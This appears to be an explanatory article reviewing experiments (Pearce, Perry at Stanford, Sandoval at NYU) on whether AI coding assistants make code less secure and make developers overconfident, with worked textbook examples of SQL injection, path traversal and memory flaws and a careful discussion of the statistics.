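# Overconfidence of developers in the security of code written with AI assistants

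## Code that works but is not secure, and how confidence in it is measured

Developers are overconfident about the security of their code when they rate it as more secure than examiners find it to be. The worry that AI assistants make this worse comes mainly from one experiment at Stanford University. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that programmers with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet rated it as more secure. Other experiments have found no loss of security, or no clear effect on confidence. The disagreement matters because many software projects rely on a person to approve code before it goes into use, and that person may approve insecure code if they wrongly believe it is safe.

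An AI assistant is a language-model tool that writes or edits code on request. Early assistants mostly completed code that a developer had started. GitHub released Copilot in June 2021, and *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked that summer. As a developer typed, Copilot sent part of the program to a language model and suggested code to insert, which the developer could accept or ignore. The model produced the most likely continuation of the text so far, which was not necessarily the best one. If public code often does something badly, the model's continuation may do it badly too.

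Later versions of Copilot added a chat window and automatic fixes. Agents go further. They take a description of a feature or a whole program, write the files, run them and revise them until they work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on jobs of three sizes. The code they had to write averaged about 155 lines for filling in functions, 1,782 for whole files and 4,120 for a project's source tree. Very few developers will read 4,000 lines as carefully as they can read a five-line suggestion before accepting it. Wu and colleagues note that people who use agents this way check whether the program runs and rarely inspect the code.

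### A query that passes its test

Code is functionally correct if, given ordinary inputs, it does what someone asked for. It has a vulnerability if a flaw lets someone make the program do what its owner did not intend. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues such flaws in the numbered Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Functional correctness and security need different tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) defines a functional test as one that supplies valid input and checks for the behaviour the task requires, and a security test as one that supplies hostile input and checks for a particular weakness.

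SQL injection, number 89 in the catalogue, makes a good example because the code is so short. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a bank's website has to look up a customer's balance. The code below, adapted from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security foundation, builds the command by joining strings:

```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"
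```

If a customer enters `tom`, the command ends in `user_name = 'tom'` and the database returns Tom's balance. A developer who tests the code this way sees the right answer. Now an attacker enters `tom' or '1'='1`, and the end of the command becomes:

```
WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name early, so the database treats everything after it as part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns every customer's balance.

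A prepared statement avoids this. The program defines the command first, with a placeholder where the name belongs, and passes in the name separately:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The database now treats whatever the attacker enters as a name. It searches for a customer named `tom' or '1'='1` and finds none. Both versions return the same balance for the input `tom`, so the developer cannot tell them apart by testing with that name. The joined version would fail for a customer named O'Brien, because the apostrophe also closes the name early. A developer who happened to test such a name would get a hint of the flaw, but it would look like a bug with apostrophes.

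### Why the developer gets no signal

A functional error tends to cause a crash, an error message or a wrong answer. A vulnerability can remain in a program for years without causing any of these, because ordinary users do not send the input that exposes it. One participant in the Stanford experiment tested a C function from the assistant for correctness, but the tests did not reveal that the function reserved too little memory for its output.

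Automated tests can also miss security flaws if they cover only function. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), a comparison of AI agents that write network software, describes three programs, all by the model Kimi-2.6, that reassemble messages from fragments. Each passed every public test, yet 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attacks on them succeeded, respectively. The programs sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the model's instructions included the overlap rule. The tests checked for correct reassembly, but none required the program to refuse a bad message.

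How often working code is insecure depends heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave six agents descriptions of only the desired function. They then ran hidden functional tests and real attacks against the resulting programs. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked, but at most 25.1% both worked and withstood the attacks. Roughly two-thirds or more of each agent's working programs were therefore insecure. This share cannot be generalized to all software, because the tasks came from places where someone had already made a mistake. It does show that passing a functional test is weak evidence of security where a flaw is likely. *SecureVibe* (2026) offers a partial explanation: when agents produced working but insecure solutions, they had planned and tested less effectively for security requirements that the task left unstated.

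Sign-off is a person's approval for code to go into use, and it may come from the author or a separate reviewer. Copilot's makers relied on it from the start. According to Pearce and colleagues, the documentation told developers to combine the tool with testing, security tools and their own judgment. But a developer who judges code by running it learns whether it works, and if seeing it work also makes it feel secure, sign-off raises confidence in the code's security without checking it.

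### The 2021 test of Copilot, with nobody at the keyboard

Pearce and colleagues made the first systematic test of whether Copilot's suggestions were secure. They wrote 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program in which a naive completion could introduce a particular weakness. Most of the weaknesses came from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. For each scenario, they asked Copilot for up to 25 completions and discarded those that would not compile. They checked the rest with CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, or by hand. Of these 1,689 programs, about 40% were vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestions were hardly better, at 39%, which matters because novices may simply accept the first one.

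One set of scenarios varied a single SQL task in 17 ways, and 152 of 407 programs allowed injection. Most of the changes made little difference, and a comment asking for code "in a secure manner" did not help. The code already in the file did matter. None of the 18 completions was vulnerable when the researchers added a safely written database function above the gap to be completed, but 17 of 18 were when the added function was vulnerable.

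The 40% figure comes from situations the researchers chose because a flaw was likely, so it is not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure, though people often quote it that way. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites another test, on general programming problems, in which a scanner found certain weaknesses in only around 2% of cases. In other ways the 40% is conservative, since Pearce and colleagues looked for just one weakness per scenario and gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt. They also did not check whether the programs did their job, so a completion that updated a database record instead of deleting it counted as non-vulnerable if it had no injection flaw. The study therefore provides little evidence about code that works but is insecure.

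It also had no human comparison. Researchers at the University of Waterloo later gave Copilot the contexts in which people had introduced vulnerabilities in real projects, and it reproduced the same flaw in about a third of cases. Because the sample included only cases where the human had failed, this shows that Copilot does not always repeat human mistakes, but not how often it adds flaws where people would have written safe code.

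The largest gap in these tests was that they left out the developer. Sandoval and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the 2021 study, called this way of testing "autopilot" because it treats the model's output as the finished program. Developers can accept, edit or reject a suggestion, so an assistant could make the final program either less or more secure. Some developers might accept bad code because a machine proposed it, while others might take only the safe suggestions and use the time they save to fix other bugs. Researchers have to watch people program to learn which happens more and what developers believe about the result, because tests of model output can't show either.

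### Comparing what developers believe with what they wrote

An experiment on this question has four parts: random assignment, a task with room for a flaw, examiners, and a question to the developer.

Random assignment determines who works with an assistant. If developers chose, those who used an assistant might differ from the rest in experience or caution, which might explain any difference in their code. The people or tasks without an assistant form the control group. Stanford's researchers and Sandoval's team put each participant in one group or the other. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had every participant do one task with Copilot and a different one without it. They varied the order and pairing so that each task had 22 people with Copilot and 22 without. This is the Adelaide experiment, named after the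 university where its first author, Zahra Mousavi, works.

The task has to leave room for a mistake. Perry and colleagues asked for a function that adds a student's name and age to a database table, which a participant could write insecurely by joining strings or securely with a prepared statement. Examiners then grade function and security separately. They need both grades because a program that does nothing is safe from most attacks. Two people usually grade each solution independently. Their agreement on security, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 across the Stanford tasks and reached 0.97 in the Adelaide experiment. "Secure" means only free of the flaws that the examiners looked for. If they use a stricter list, more participants count as overconfident, both with and without an assistant.

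The last measure is the self-rating, in which developers say whether the code they submitted is secure. Perry and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely", and Mousavi and colleagues used nearly the same words with a five-point scale. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues tested Google's Gemini. They asked developers to rate the security of their solution on a seven-point scale and graded the code from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five weaknesses avoided.

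These scales do not convert into each other, so subtracting a security score of 2 out of 5 from a self-rating of 5 out of 7 does not measure overconfidence. Mousavi and colleagues used a simple alternative. They took the solutions that the examiners had found insecure and counted how many of the people who wrote them answered "Disagree" or "Strongly Disagree". The recognition rate is the proportion of insecure solutions whose writers recognised in this way that they were insecure. The measure is rather blunt, because someone who answers "Neutral" counts as not having recognised the flaw, although that doubt might be enough to make them ask for a review.

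A low recognition rate shows overconfidence but not its cause, since developers misjudged the security of their code long before language models existed. Only a comparison with the control group can detect added overconfidence, the part caused by the assistant.

Suppose that 100 developers work with an AI assistant and 100 without one, that 60 in each group write insecure code, and that everyone who fails to recognise the problem believes their code is secure. If 12 of the 60 recognise it in each group, the recognition rate is 20% in both. Most developers who wrote insecure code are then overconfident, but the assistant has not added to the overconfidence. If only 3 of the 60 recognise it in the group with the assistant, the rate there falls to 5%. The assistant has then added overconfidence, because 57 developers in that group trust insecure code, compared with 48 in the other.

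| Group | Write insecure code | Recognise it | Recognition rate | Trust insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 of 100 | 12 | 20% | 48 |
| Assistant, no added overconfidence | 60 of 100 | 12 | 20% | 48 |
| Assistant, added overconfidence | 60 of 100 | 3 | 5% | 57 |
| Assistant, safer code but less recognition | 30 of 100 | 3 | 10% | 27 |

In that row, the assistant halves the number of insecure solutions, but the developers who wrote them recognise the problem half as often as those in the control group. Going by the recognition rate, developers have become worse judges of their own insecure code. Yet only 27 people trust insecure code instead of 48, so fewer flaws would get past a developer's sign-off. The number of insecure solutions that developers trust is the total number of insecure solutions multiplied by the share they fail to recognise, and an assistant can lower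 the total while raising that share.

The last column is also safer to compare between the groups. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 alike, but the recognition rate covers only the developers who wrote insecure code, and the assistant may have changed who they are. If it prevents careful developers' mistakes but not careless ones', the recognition rate will fall even though nobody's judgment has got worse.

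Sample size is the other difficulty. With 60 insecure solutions per group, one group might recognize 12 as insecure and the other 3. If an assistant had no effect on recognition, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about one time in forty. With 20 insecure solutions per group and the same proportions, 4 and 1, it would occur by chance about one time in three. The Stanford experiment had 33 people with an assistant and 14 without.

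## The Stanford experiment that found less secure code and more confidence

The 2021 test of Copilot involved no developers, but Perry and colleagues watched 47 people solve programming problems, with or without an AI assistant, and then asked them how secure they thought each answer was. Their paper first appeared in November 2022, and a computer security conference published it a year later.

### Who took part and what they did

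The researchers recruited 54 people from two large US universities and four companies, and gave each a $30 gift card for up to two hours of work. Seven failed a screening question or quit. Of the 47 who remained, 31 were undergraduates, 9 were graduate students and 7 were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. They made the first group larger because they wanted more material on how people use an assistant. Because the control group had only 14 people, each person accounts for about 7 percentage points in any percentage reported for that group.

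About the same share of each group had taken a computer security class (10 of the 33 participants with the assistant and 4 of the 14 without it). But six of the seven professionals were in the assistant group, so the control group had 13 students and one professional.

The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model trained on public code. Participants typed a prompt into a panel, such as a description of a function or its first line, and the model continued the text. They could copy the result into their editor and change the temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is.

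Both groups could use the web, so the experiment compares an assistant plus the web with the web alone. People in the control group could copy code from a forum or read a library's documentation. The researchers also told everyone at the start that the problems were security-related. Developers rarely get that reminder before a routine job, so participants may have thought harder about security than they would at work.

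The analysis covers five tasks:

- **Encryption:** write two Python functions that encrypt and decrypt text with the same key.
- **Signing:** write a Python function that signs a message with a given key, so that others can check who sent it.
- **Directory:** write a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file is inside the directory `/safedir`.
- **SQL:** write a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to a database table.
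- **C:** write a C function that turns a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000".

A sixth task asked for a JavaScript function that displays a user's text in the browser. The researchers dropped it because the wording was too vague. Many participants showed the text in a pop-up box or wrote it to the browser's log, so they could not make the mistake the task was meant to test.

### How many answers were secure

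Two of the researchers listed the mistakes in every answer and ranked them by severity. They called an answer "secure" if it had no security mistakes and, on some tasks, "partially secure" if it had only a less serious one. They did not grade the security of answers that did not run or that used a library they could not identify. The table shows the number of fully secure answers on the four tasks where the groups differed, calculated from the percentages in the published paper.

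| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Signing | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Directory | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| SQL | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |

The control group did better on all four tasks, but no more than half of its members wrote fully secure code on any of them.

With groups this small, a few grading decisions can change the results a lot. In the first preprint, Perry and colleagues counted 13 secure SQL answers (39%) with the assistant and 9 (64%) without. In the published version, the counts fell to 12 and 7. That change of three answers narrowed the gap from 25 percentage points to 14.

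On the encryption task, participants with the assistant more often used trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another, and more often left out authentication, which lets the recipient detect whether someone has altered the encrypted text. The assistant gave one participant code that used a sound modern cipher and produced an authentication tag, but did not return the tag with the encrypted text. The participant, who had a doctorate and 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class, concluded that the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code.

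Only 3% of the answers written with the assistant had a secure signing function, against 21% of those written without it, but the usual mistake was equally common in both groups. That mistake was a poor source of random numbers, which can let an attacker work out the signing key. In the first preprint's breakdown, it appears in 21 of 33 answers with the assistant and 9 of 14 without, or 64% of each group. The share of secure answers differed because 11 answers with the assistant and only 2 without got no security grade. The assistant tended to suggest libraries that are described as insecure in their own documentation. One participant with 44 years of experience accepted such a suggestion, added a missing import, tested that the signatures worked and submitted the code.

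The SQL result is clearer. The assistant often built commands by joining strings, which allows SQL injection. Twelve of its 33 users submitted code with that flaw, compared with 1 of the 14 people in the control group.

Results on the C task were mixed. In lecture slides based on the earlier grading, Perry and colleagues put the share of secure answers at 21% in both groups. The assistant was poor at C and often answered in JavaScript or Go. No participant copied its output directly into a C answer. Some participants solved an easier version of the task, such as printing the number without commas, and so had fewer chances to make a security mistake.

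One kind of error appeared only among people with the assistant. A standard signed integer in C runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A program can handle negative numbers by multiplying them by −1, but this fails for the lowest value because 2,147,483,648 is too large to store. A developer who tests the function only with 7000000 and −7000000 will not notice the error.

### The directory check that looks right

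The directory task is the only one of the five that stated a security requirement. It said that the function must not give access to files outside `/safedir`. One participant first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added the restriction to the prompt. The assistant returned a function that refused any path that did not start with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. In outline, the check was:

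```
if path.startswith("/safedir"):
    return open(path)
return None
```

A developer might test this function with `/safedir/notes.txt`, which it opens, and `/etc/passwd`, which it refuses. Both results are correct, and the code reads almost like the requirement.

The trouble is that a path is a set of directions, and its first few characters do not settle where it ends. Two dots mean "go up to the parent directory". An attacker can therefore ask for:

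```
/safedir/../etc/passwd
```

This text starts with "/safedir", so it passes the check. The operating system then enters `/safedir`, goes back up, enters `/etc` and opens the file of user accounts. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, includes nearly the same faulty check in a program that deletes files.

A developer who knows about `..` might reject any path that contains it. That check does not stop symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to another location. If `/safedir/b` links to a directory outside `/safedir`, the path `/safedir/b/a.txt` starts with `/safedir` and contains no `..`, but it opens a file there. The researchers used this as a test case. They graded an answer as secure only if it stopped both `..` and symbolic links, and as partially secure if it stopped one of them.

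The check's third flaw is that it also accepts a neighbouring directory called `/safedir-private`, because "/safedir" has no trailing slash. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* describes this mistake in Java code that otherwise handles the path correctly.

The remedy is to work out where the path really leads before checking it. MITRE recommends a built-in function for this, such as `realpath`, which removes the dots and follows the links:

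```
real = os.path.realpath(path)
if real.startswith("/safedir/"):
    return open(real)
return None
```

For `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, the variable `real` now holds `/etc/passwd`, and the function refuses to open it.

According to Perry and colleagues, people who solved the task securely either already knew this technique or found it while searching the web. They suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less. In that group, 25 of 33 answers did not handle the dots and 29 did not handle links. The assistant was involved in most of these mistakes, though that does not prove it caused them all. Ten of the 14 people without the assistant also did not give a fully secure answer.

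### Whether chance could explain the difference

The 14 people in the control group wrote more secure code on four tasks than the 33 who had the assistant, but groups this small can differ by chance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Perry and colleagues used a regression to estimate the assistant's effect while accounting for differences in participants' security classes, student status and years of programming. In the published version, the effect across the tasks combined has a p-value of 0.056, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in 18 if the assistant had no effect. The p-value for encryption alone is 0.018, which is still not significant because testing five tasks requires a stricter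 threshold.

The more tests researchers run, the more likely they are to get a striking result by luck. If the assistant had no effect, one test would still have a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, and five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). To correct for multiple comparisons, researchers require a lower p-value for each test. The simplest method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 for five tasks. The encryption result had a p-value of 0.018, so it misses that threshold.

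Missing the significance threshold does not show that the assistant was harmless, since a sample this small could easily miss a real effect. In the first preprint's regression, Perry and colleagues estimated that using the assistant cut the odds of an at least partially secure encryption answer to about a fifth of the control group's. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 97% of the control group's odds, or from a very large effect to almost none.

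Yet the abstract states that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". Tests on individual tasks, which compared the shares of insecure answers, support this. On the encryption task, 17 of 33 people with the assistant and 3 of 14 without it wrote insecure code. On the SQL task, the counts were 12 of 33 and 1 of 14. Both differences had p-values below 0.05 in Welch's t-test, which compares two groups of unequal size and spread.

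The choice of statistical test matters with so few participants. The first preprint used z-tests, which rely on large samples, and also reported significant differences on signing and the directory task. With Welch's test, the p-values for both rose to 0.1. Fisher's exact test, which is conservative and suited to small samples, gives p-values of about 0.10 for the insecure encryption answers and 0.07 for the SQL answers. The researchers also tested for particular mistakes, such as trivial ciphers and mishandled links, and each extra test increased the chance of a false positive.

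"Significantly" is therefore defensible for two of the tasks individually, but too strong for the code as a whole. Perry and colleagues don't use the word in the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, where they say only that the code was less secure, which is the better summary. The assistant probably did make the code less secure on these tasks, but the evidence falls a little short of the usual standard.

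### What participants believed about their code

After the programming session, participants rated how confident they were that each answer was secure, from 1 (least confident) to 5 (most confident), with 3 as neutral. The average rating was higher in the group with the assistant on every task.

The first preprint also lists average self-ratings separately for people whose answers were secure and insecure:

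| Task | Assistant, secure answers | Assistant, insecure answers | No assistant, secure answers | No assistant, insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.00 |
| Signing | 5.00 | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| Directory | 3.25 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| SQL | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| C | 3.38 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

On all five tasks, people who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated their code as more secure than people who wrote insecure code without it. The gap was widest for encryption, where the ratings were 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. People who got encryption wrong without the assistant tended to suspect their mistake, while those who had used it leaned slightly towards thinking their code was right.

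The table also shows that in the control group, people with secure answers were more confident than people with insecure answers on every task, although the difference was sometimes tiny. In the group with the assistant, people with insecure answers were more confident on the encryption, directory and C tasks. A manager who relied on these self-ratings to decide which of that group's code needed a second look would have sent the wrong code for review on three of the five tasks.

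Still, the confidence was mild. Most of the averages for insecure code written with the assistant were between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". The SQL average was 2.71, so people who submitted injectable code leaned towards doubting its security. The directory task came closest to plain overconfidence, with an average of 3.94 among people whose function allowed access to files outside the permitted directory. The control group's average for that task was 3.33, so the assistant can account for only the difference of about 0.6 points.

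Some of these averages are also based on very few people. Only three people in the control group wrote insecure encryption code, so the average of 2.0 reflects at most three ratings. One rating two points higher would have raised it to 2.67. The 2.0 for SQL comes from the single control participant whose code allowed injection, and the perfect 5.0 for secure signing in the assistant group also comes from one person.

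Perry and colleagues report no significance test on the self-ratings in the first preprint, the published paper or its appendix. The claim that the assistant made people more confident rests on comparing averages. All five comparisons among insecure answers point the same way, which is some evidence for the claim. If each were an independent coin toss, that would happen one time in 32. But the same people rated all five tasks, and someone who is generally confident will raise several averages at once, so luck is a more likely explanation than that figure suggests. When Mousavi and colleagues tested self-ratings of this kind in 2026, they found no statistically significant effect of Copilot.

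As with recognition rates, the assistant may also have changed who wrote the insecure code, which could shift these averages even if nobody's judgment changed. The higher overall averages don't have this problem, but they also lack a significance test.

### Trust, copying and editing

People with the assistant also rated how much they had trusted it to produce secure code. On every task, those with insecure answers reported more trust than those with secure answers. One of the largest gaps was on the directory task, where trust averaged 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers.

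Trust may have led people to accept bad code, but only four people with the assistant solved the directory task securely, and participants were asked about trust only after they had finished. Someone who noticed that the assistant's code didn't handle links would fix it and then report low trust. In that case, knowledge of security explains both the secure answer and the distrust.

As a second, behavioural measure, the researchers recorded how often participants copied the assistant's output into their editor, and compared people with and without security experience.

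| Task | Outputs copied, no security experience | Outputs copied, security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Directory | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| SQL | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| C | 0% | 0% |

Participants with security experience were much more selective about copying the assistant's code on the encryption and SQL tasks, but experience made hardly any difference on the signing and directory tasks. The SQL task had the highest copying rate, which the researchers attributed to most participants not knowing JavaScript well and the assistant writing it fluently. Participants were thus most willing to copy code when they were least able to judge it. Copying is an imperfect measure of trust, though, because someone can use the assistant's idea without copying its code, or copy code in order to fix it.

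The researchers therefore also measured how far each final answer was from the closest output the assistant had produced for that person. They found that 87% of the secure answers had required significant edits. Some insecure answers were nearly identical to the assistant's output, and others were far from it. This fits the view that secure code came from people who corrected the assistant. But the measure cannot distinguish someone who reworked a suggestion from someone who ignored it and wrote the function alone, because both answers end up far from the assistant's text.

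The paper also links secure code to more active use of the assistant. On encryption, 20% of the people who changed the temperature gave insecure answers, against 70% of those who didn't. On SQL, the figures were 20% and 47%. Higher temperatures may have produced better code, since the default setting of 0 makes the model stick to its most likely continuation. Perry and colleagues note that people who are comfortable with programming tools may also be more likely both to explore the settings and to write safer code. Participants chose their own settings, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Few participants took the more obvious step of mentioning security in their prompts.

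### The limits the researchers named

The main limitation, according to Perry and colleagues, is that most participants were university students. Professional developers may know more about security and have more reason to test their code, and their employers may give them assistants adapted to the company's software. The experiment offers no way to check whether these differences matter, because the control group, which worked without an assistant, included only one professional.

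The researchers acknowledge that the assistant's position on the screen and its speed may also have affected the results. Participants had to go to a separate panel, write a prompt and wait for an answer. The researchers also found it hard to tell how much the assistant had influenced a given answer, even though two of them watched all the screen recordings to trace where the mistakes came from. Many answers mixed the assistant's code with the participant's own work and material from the web.

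Among participants with the assistant, non-native English speakers were less likely to write a correct directory function, and there was weaker evidence that their encryption was less secure. Neither difference appeared in the control group. If using the assistant well depended partly on wording prompts well in English, it may have served some participants worse than others. But splitting 47 people by both language and group leaves very few in each subgroup, and the researchers said they would need a larger sample to study subtler effects like this one.

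## Two experiments in which assistants did not make code less secure

Two other research teams compared developers with and without an assistant, and neither found the loss of security seen in the Stanford experiment. A New York University team ran its experiment in 2022, the same year as Stanford's preprint. The other team tested Google's Gemini with 159 developers, more than three times Stanford's number, and published in 2026. Neither result proves that assistants have no effect, and the two experiments differ a lot in what we can learn from them about confidence.

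### A shopping list in C

Sandoval and colleagues asked students to write a shopping list program in C. The program uses a linked list, which stores each item's name, price and quantity along with the memory address of the next item. The researchers supplied one of the program's 12 functions and gave the students two weeks to write the other 11, including functions to add, swap and remove items and to save the list to a file. They worked on their own computers through an online editor and could use the web.

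C makes programmers manage memory themselves, and the researchers deliberately made the task harder. For example, they numbered positions in the list from 1, which can easily lead to mistakes by programmers used to starting at 0.

The assistant imitated Copilot. OpenAI's model code-cushman-001 suggested the next few lines whenever a student stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 submitted code, 29 with the assistant and 29 without. Most were undergraduates or master's students, and more than half of those who answered had never written a linked list in C before.

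Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading all the code together, without knowing which group each program came from. They called a flaw severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

One second-year student with the assistant submitted a function that turns a list item into text. In outline, it did this:

```
sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f price ea",
        head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
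```

A line near the top of the file set the maximum length of the text at 100 characters. An item called "milk" fits, and the function passed the basic tests. But `sprintf` keeps writing until it runs out of text, so a 500-character name makes the program write past the end of the space and over whatever comes next in memory. The safe version, `snprintf`, takes a maximum length and stops there. This kind of flaw was about equally common with and without the assistant.

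### What a non-inferiority test can establish

Sandoval and colleagues wanted to know whether the assistant made code worse. A conventional significance test is poorly suited to showing that it didn't, because the test assumes that the groups are equal, and failing to reject that assumption may only mean that the sample was too small. Axelsson (2025) points out in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that this doubt remains however large the study is.

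Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper treatment is about as good as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which reverses the starting assumption. They choose a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate, and assume that the new treatment is worse by at least that much. They then check whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

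Sandoval and colleagues set the margin at 10%. In symbols, with μ for a group's true average number of severe flaws per line, the test weighs these two possibilities:

- **Starting assumption:** μ with the assistant is more than 1.10 × μ without it.
- **Alternative:** μ with the assistant is less than 1.10 × μ without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control group averages 10 severe flaws per 100 lines, which puts the limit at 11. If the group with the assistant averages 9, it is 2 flaws below the limit. How easily luck could produce that gap depends on the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment. With a standard error of 1, the gap is two standard errors wide. A group whose true average was 11 would do this well only about 2% of the time, so the researchers could reject the starting assumption. With a standard error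 of 2, such a group would do this well about 16% of the time, and the researchers could not reject the assumption, even though the assistant's group had fewer flaws than the control group.

When the researchers included every function that compiled, the p-value for severe flaws per line was 0.04. Since this is below 0.05, they concluded that the assistant's users produced severe flaws at a rate at most 10% higher than the control group's. The 10% is an upper limit and does not mean that they found 10% more flaws, or that the groups were equal.

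Among functions that also passed their tests, the average rate of severe flaws was 22% lower with the assistant than without it, but individual students varied so much that the test could not quite rule out a rate 10% higher (p = 0.06). Sandoval and colleagues describe the comparisons for severe flaws as statistically significant, but 0.06 misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result for these functions is better described as inconclusive. These functions matter more in practice because developers are more likely to use code that works.

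The p-value of 0.04 is not very strong evidence either. Axelsson notes that the European Medicines Agency accepts only 95% two-sided intervals for such trials, which amounts to requiring a p-value below 0.025 here. The 10% margin is a convention borrowed from medicine, and software security has no agreed figure, as Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge. A company that writes payment software, for example, might not tolerate a 10% increase in severe flaws. Sandoval and colleagues published their data so that others could try different margins.

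The researchers assigned all 105 volunteers to groups at random, but 47 never submitted usable code. Having an assistant may have affected who dropped out, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Axelsson also warns that delivering a treatment sloppily makes two groups look alike, which in a non-inferiority trial counts as success. The students worked unsupervised for two weeks. The researchers blocked other language models inside the editor, but if some of the control group used Copilot elsewhere, the groups would have looked more similar than they should.

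### Flaws per line and flaws per function

The favourable result depends on counting flaws per line of code. Sandoval and colleagues report 2.21 severe flaws per compiling function with the assistant, slightly above the 2.09 without it.

Longer code can explain such a reversal. If two students write the same function with two severe flaws each, one in 20 lines and the other in 25, the shorter version has 0.10 flaws per line and the longer one 0.08. The longer version looks 20% safer, although an attacker has just as many flaws to exploit. The assistant's users submitted more code, 281 lines on average against 248, but they also finished more functions, and the published figures don't show whether each function was longer.

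The two measures also weight students differently. For flaws per line, the researchers calculated a rate for each student and averaged the rates, so every student counted equally. For flaws per function, they pooled all the functions in a group, so students who finished more functions counted for more.

The published totals also contain an error, since they do not match the 11 rows above them. Those rows add up to 443 severe flaws in 226 compiling functions with the assistant and 306 in 169 without it. The table below compares the published figures with ones recalculated from the rows.

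| Severe flaws per function | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling functions, published total | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Compiling functions, sum of the rows | 1.96 | 1.81 |
| Compiling functions, each of the 11 weighted equally | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Functions that passed tests, published total | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| Functions that passed tests, sum of the rows | 2.11 | 2.13 |

Part of the difference in the totals comes from which functions people finished. The assistant's users completed more of the difficult ones, so weighting the 11 functions equally nearly closes the gap. For example, 24 of them wrote a compiling function to update an item, compared with 14 people in the control group. That function averaged around three severe flaws, while the one that saves the list averaged 0.29 in both groups.

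The totals also hide differences between tasks. In the function that updates an item, people with the assistant averaged 3.67 severe flaws and people without it averaged 2.71. In the function that removes duplicates, the averages were 0.93 with the assistant and 1.67 without it. Sandoval and colleagues concluded that it was hard to say how an assistant would affect the security of any particular task. The safest summary is that the overall difference was small and its direction depends on how one counts the flaws.

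### Where the flaws came from

The editor recorded which suggestions each student accepted, so the researchers could trace 564 flaws in the assistant group's code to either the student or the assistant. Students wrote 60% of the lines themselves, and those lines contained 63% of the flaws. The remaining lines came from the assistant, with or without later edits, and contained 36%.

| Origin | Share of lines | Share of flaws |
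|---|---|---|
| Written by the student | 60% | 63% |
| Suggested and kept unchanged | 16% | 16% |
| Suggested and then edited | 18% | 20% |

A line from the assistant was thus about as likely to contain a flaw as a line from a student, so replacing one with the other made little difference to security. The researchers also audited five complete programs that code-cushman-001 wrote alone. Going by the rows of their table, these averaged 1.8 severe flaws per function, the same as the control group's rate.

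The row for edited suggestions shows that edited code had at least as many security flaws for its length as unchanged code. This suggests that students were not generally using their edits to repair flaws. Sandoval and colleagues noticed that people changed things such as variable names but often left the flaw in place.

They also traced one flaw through the recordings. To store an item's name safely, the program has to copy the text. Many students stored only the text's memory address. If the program later frees and reuses that memory, the list item points to something else. This flaw, called use after free, was more common in the assistant's group than in the control group.

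Of the 24 assistant users whose final code contained the flaw, 17 first encountered it in a suggestion and 7 first wrote it themselves. Even when a student introduced the flaw, the model usually suggested it later. One student received 69 suggestions containing the flaw, accepted five and submitted code with four instances of it. Another accepted ten of 20 such suggestions and submitted code with five instances. Rejecting most bad suggestions therefore gives little protection if the model keeps repeating the same one. Two students wrote the flaw without ever receiving a suggestion that contained it.

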